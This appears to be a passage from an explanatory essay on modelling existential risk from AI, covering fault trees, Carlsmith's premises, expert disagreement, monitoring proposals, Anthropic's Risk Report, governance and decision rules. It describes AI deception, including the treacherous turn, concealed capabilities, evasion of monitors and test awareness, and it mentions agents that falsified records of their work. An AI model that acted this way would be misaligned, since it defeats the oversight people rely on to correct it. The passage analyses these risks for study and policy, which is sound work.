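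Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly than most writers, to cover confinement, limits on self-improvement and the use of other AIs to police the machine. They describe two barriers, one that stops a machine from becoming superintelligent and one that contains it if it does. They join the two failures with "or" in one sentence, but in the next they describe a case in which both barriers must fail. They must mean the latter, since a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. If each barrier independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that both fail is 25%, compared with 75% for at least one failing.

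People could try to make the machine's goals safe by proving mathematically that they will stay safe, by training the machine as it grows, or in some other way. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, because the theory is wrong, because of a bug, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can happen before the machine starts improving itself or while it does so. Together, these combinations give 30 places where safety research might help.

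For part of this branch, Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate to use, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". A machine might need safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction all at once, or one of these might be enough. Suppose there are four such measures, and each works 70% of the time, independently of the others. Safety then fails about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if any one measure is enough, but about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) if all four are necessary. Better estimates of how well each measure works won't help much until somebody knows which gate is right.

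Barrett and Baum also left out probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, explains that much work on AI catastrophes is hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguard to fund first. A fault tree also covers only the disasters its makers thought of. Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out dictators with obedient machines and the gradual loss of human influence, and they assumed that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself.

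### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the tree to study a dispute between Goertzel and Bostrom. Goertzel had published long criticisms of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and three of their disagreements match conditions in the tree.

One question is whether people could recognise a dangerous AI early enough to contain it. Bostrom expects a treacherous turn, in which the machine hides its values until it is strong. Goertzel thinks a moderately intelligent machine couldn't keep up such a "web of lies" and would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this early disclosure the "sordid stumble".

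Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give a machine good values. Bostrom thinks it is very hard because human values are complicated. Goertzel replies that machines are getting better at learning complicated things, so the task may be harder than most but not extraordinarily hard.

Finally, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about what happens if people give a machine the wrong values. Bostrom expects a machine to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel suspects that superintelligent minds will converge on values such as joy, growth and choice, though he admits that these might be abstract enough to allow things we would find abhorrent.

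Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities, and decided how much weight to give Bostrom on each point, with the rest going to Goertzel:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience and multiplied:

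Bostrom: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

Goertzel: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

Weighted mixture: 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writing. They said they had put little effort into the estimates and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also thought 25% was probably too high, because it assumes that somebody will create a seed AI.

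The exercise is more useful for showing where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, and that ratio is the product of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 for the machine's own attempts. The treacherous turn gets most of the attention but contributes the least to it, because Baum and colleagues treat spotting bad values as only one part of containment.

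They gave Bostrom little weight on that point partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with lies. This reason is weaker now, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified records of their work. But people found out, which is closer to what Goertzel predicted. Giving Bostrom a weight of 0.9 on containment would raise the overall figure only from 25% to 29%.

The tree also shows a drawback of confinement. A sealed machine is less likely to gain power, but it may have less chance to learn human values. Suppose strict confinement cuts the chance of a containment failure from 0.6 to 0.3 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.9. The product rises from 0.24 to 0.27, so confinement slightly increases the risk. If the confined machine has a large library of human decisions and moral argument, and the chance of unsafe goals rises only to 0.5, the product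 falls to 0.15. Today's language models learn from such a library before anyone confines them, so this drawback may be smaller than it seemed in 2017.

### When failures share a cause

The probability that two independent failures both happen is the product of their probabilities. If confinement has a 30% chance of failing, and a machine's goals independently have a 30% chance of being unsafe, there is a 9% chance of both.

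Now suppose that one project in four is rushed. In a rushed project each failure has a probability of 0.9, and in any other project each has a probability of 0.1. Taken separately, each failure is still as likely as before:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

But the chance of both is:

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21

The combined risk is 21%, more than twice the 9% expected if the two safeguards failed independently, although neither has become less reliable on average. A third safeguard with the same record would cut the risk to 2.7% if failures were independent. Here it would cut the risk only to about 18%, because all the safeguards tend to fail together in rushed projects. Halving the number of rushed projects would reduce the risk to 11% without any new safeguard.

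Beliefs can be linked in the same way. When Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom and Goertzel equal weight on every point, they got 26%. That calculation allows Bostrom to be right about one point and Goertzel about the next. Someone who thought one of them must be right about everything, and that each was equally likely to be the one, would average their two totals instead and get 31%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

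The best-known attempt to put a probability on each step comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He relies less than Barrett and Baum do on sudden self-improvement or a single dominant machine. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build and afford AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
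| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith published this estimate in 2021 and added a note in May 2022 raising it to more than 10%.

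The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did, given what AI systems can do and how much companies spend on them. Setting both to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged gives an overall probability of about 10%. The later premises are harder to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's, found the evidence for power-seeking concerning but inconclusive.

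Yudkowsky's general objection to estimates like this is that they commit what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people must be worse at controlling them than hoped, so permanent loss of power becomes more likely.

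Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is meant to assume that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to imagine a surprising world well enough to estimate what would happen next in it. Slight caution about each premise can also make the final estimate much too low. If all six premises deserve 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously writes 70% each time gets 12%. However, a single overall guess can hide a weak step that nobody would accept if it were written down. Splitting the argument up is still worthwhile, as long as people compare the product with their overall judgement and try to explain any large gap.

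### How far apart are the estimates?

Several outside reviewers read Carlsmith's report and gave their own estimates for the six premises of its argument. Thorstad's came to 0.00002% overall, and Soares's came to more than 77%, nearly four million times as high.

Other estimates vary almost as widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk below 1%, a figure cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Katja Grace led a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

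These figures don't all measure the same risk. Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 from power-seeking machines, LeCun gave no such conditions, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. But these differences can't explain the gap between Thorstad's and Soares's estimates.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts that cites LeCun, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Better information won't be enough to end the disagreement, though. The Forecasting Research Institute held long, structured discussions between a group of worried forecasters and a group of sceptics. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

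*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists had said on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they disagree mostly about causes and predictions, not morality. This is mildly encouraging, because events can settle a disagreement about predictions. The two groups of forecasters agreed, for example, that it would matter a lot whether evaluators found before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

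### A standard that assumes the risk holds still

Most organisations manage risk by following a standard such as ISO 31000. They identify what could go wrong, judge how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then decide what to do. In 2020 Bradley argued that every step of this process fails for a superintelligence. Nobody knows what such a machine would do, so managers will imagine something like a human burglar and miss the stranger possibilities. They also have no past cases from which to judge likelihood. Breaking the danger into parts, as nuclear engineers do, won't help if nobody has identified the danger.

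Bradley's strongest point is that a superintelligence could work against the people managing it. Unlike a flood, it could study the defences against it and look for a way round them, as professional criminals and terrorists do. It might also exploit linked failures, which standard methods handle badly. Bradley's example is a broken cable in a chemical plant that also damages unrelated backup equipment.

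Bradley therefore wanted to borrow from policing, where investigators watch for the preparations that usually come before an attack, such as gathering information and rehearsing. Sensors that the machine couldn't reach would track signs such as its power use and processor load. A separate AI would look for unusual patterns, and a person could then restrict the machine or switch it off.

Watching for preparation is sensible, but these sensors would be a poor way to do it, because a language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word whether it is writing a recipe or planning a break-in. The proposal also works only if a treacherous turn leaves a trace. Bradley admitted that if it might not, nobody can build a practical tool to detect it.

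By 2026 at least one developer was treating concealment as a central part of the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misaligned models through an argument with eight main claims, rather than just listing them in a table of likelihoods and consequences. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

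These claims could fail for the same reason, even though they look like separate layers of protection. A model that was very good at hiding things could conceal its abilities, pass the company's tests and evade its monitors. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and greater awareness of being tested among the limitations of its argument. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can't count as an independent check on whether Claude is hiding something.

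In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mostly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

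The review supports Bradley's main worry better than it supports Bradley's solution. It also implies that the risk is low mostly because models aren't yet capable enough to do much harm, and their capabilities are changing quickly. If so, each improvement removes some of that safety, and the other protections have to make up the difference.

### Who can check, and who can make them?

Outside reviewers see only what a company lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for the November assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and it could disclose whether its findings depended on anything the company had removed. The findings depended heavily on removed material.

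Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from rivals, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

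In 2019 Nindler concluded that the United Nations' legal and institutional powers were too weak to provide that kind of oversight. McLean and colleagues list the remedies Nindler discussed: a treaty to regulate AI research and development, international oversight, an enforcement agency and, as a last resort, force. Wilson had already found in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies* (2013) that AI didn't fit neatly into existing treaties, which left countries more or less free to develop it without safeguards.

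Since then the UN has mostly held discussions. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) describes meetings in September 2025 at which officials and industry figures called for more international scrutiny. NYU CIC's *Aware but Unwired* reports that the Security Council held an informal dialogue on AI a year later. Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that in the same month Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and said he would urge companies to reduce it. His office has no power to compel them to do so.

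The UN does have legal means to act, since the Security Council can declare almost anything a threat to peace, order countries to act and authorise force. But the United States and China, which lead AI development, can each veto such a decision. A treaty would face much the same obstacle, since it binds only the countries that join. The main problem is disagreement among the UN's most powerful members, which a new agency wouldn't resolve.

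The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before anyone has decided what they should check. A company that pays its own auditor can also choose a lenient one, unless the standards prevent it.

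The European Commission has powers that don't depend on consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to the oversight Nindler wanted, but it applies to only one market and excludes systems used purely for military purposes. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the testing of unreleased models. That would be a serious gap, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

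On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach developers that European law can't. But the G20 can't enforce its agreements, and this one is still only a proposal.

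### Deciding without a reliable probability

All of these governments have to act before anyone knows how large the risk is. One approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Another is precaution, which in its strictest form means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose, with invented values, that a government can let developers go ahead, make them go more slowly with outside checks, or ban advanced AI:

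| Choice | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slow down, with checks | 90 | −80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Checks have the highest expected value if the chance that AI is dangerous is between about 1% and 53%. Below that range the government should let developers go ahead, and above it a ban is best. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 20% can therefore agree on checks without first settling their disagreement about the risk, although a forecaster who puts it at 0.38% would still object to checks.

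The best objection to this method is that guesses can determine the answer. If the government counts the loss of all future generations, and so changes −1,000 to −1,000,000, checks become worthwhile at a risk of about one in 100,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event like this, so anyone can reach the policy they prefer by choosing suitable numbers.

Strict precaution doesn't need a probability. In this example, it leads to a ban because the worst result of a ban is 0. But it would lead to the same ban if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. A more basic objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precautions carry their own risks. A ban might prevent AI from stopping a pandemic that kills a billion people. Adding that possibility to the table gives a ban a terrible worst case too, so the rule no longer clearly favours it. Barrett and Baum likewise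 point out that a superintelligence could help with other global catastrophes.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower kind of precaution. He would focus on the worst case only if people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the safe option, and face alternatives that could have unacceptable outcomes. The first and third conditions arguably hold for superintelligence. The second is harder to accept because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could achieve.

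Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that analysts can deal with uncertainty in other ways than asking experts for probabilities. Besides the two rules above, a long-established one is to minimise regret, the difference between a choice's result and the best result available. In the example, going ahead could leave the government 1,000 worse off than it might have been, a ban 100 worse off, and checks only 80. The rule therefore favours checks, and it needs no probabilities, though adding another option can change which of the original options it favours.

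Checks come out best here on both regret and expected value because the figure of −80 assumes that they would catch most of the danger in time. If they caught only half of it and the figure was −500, a ban would minimise regret, and checks would have the best expected value only for risks between about 2% and 15%. The METR reviewers' doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk are therefore directly relevant to the choice of policy.
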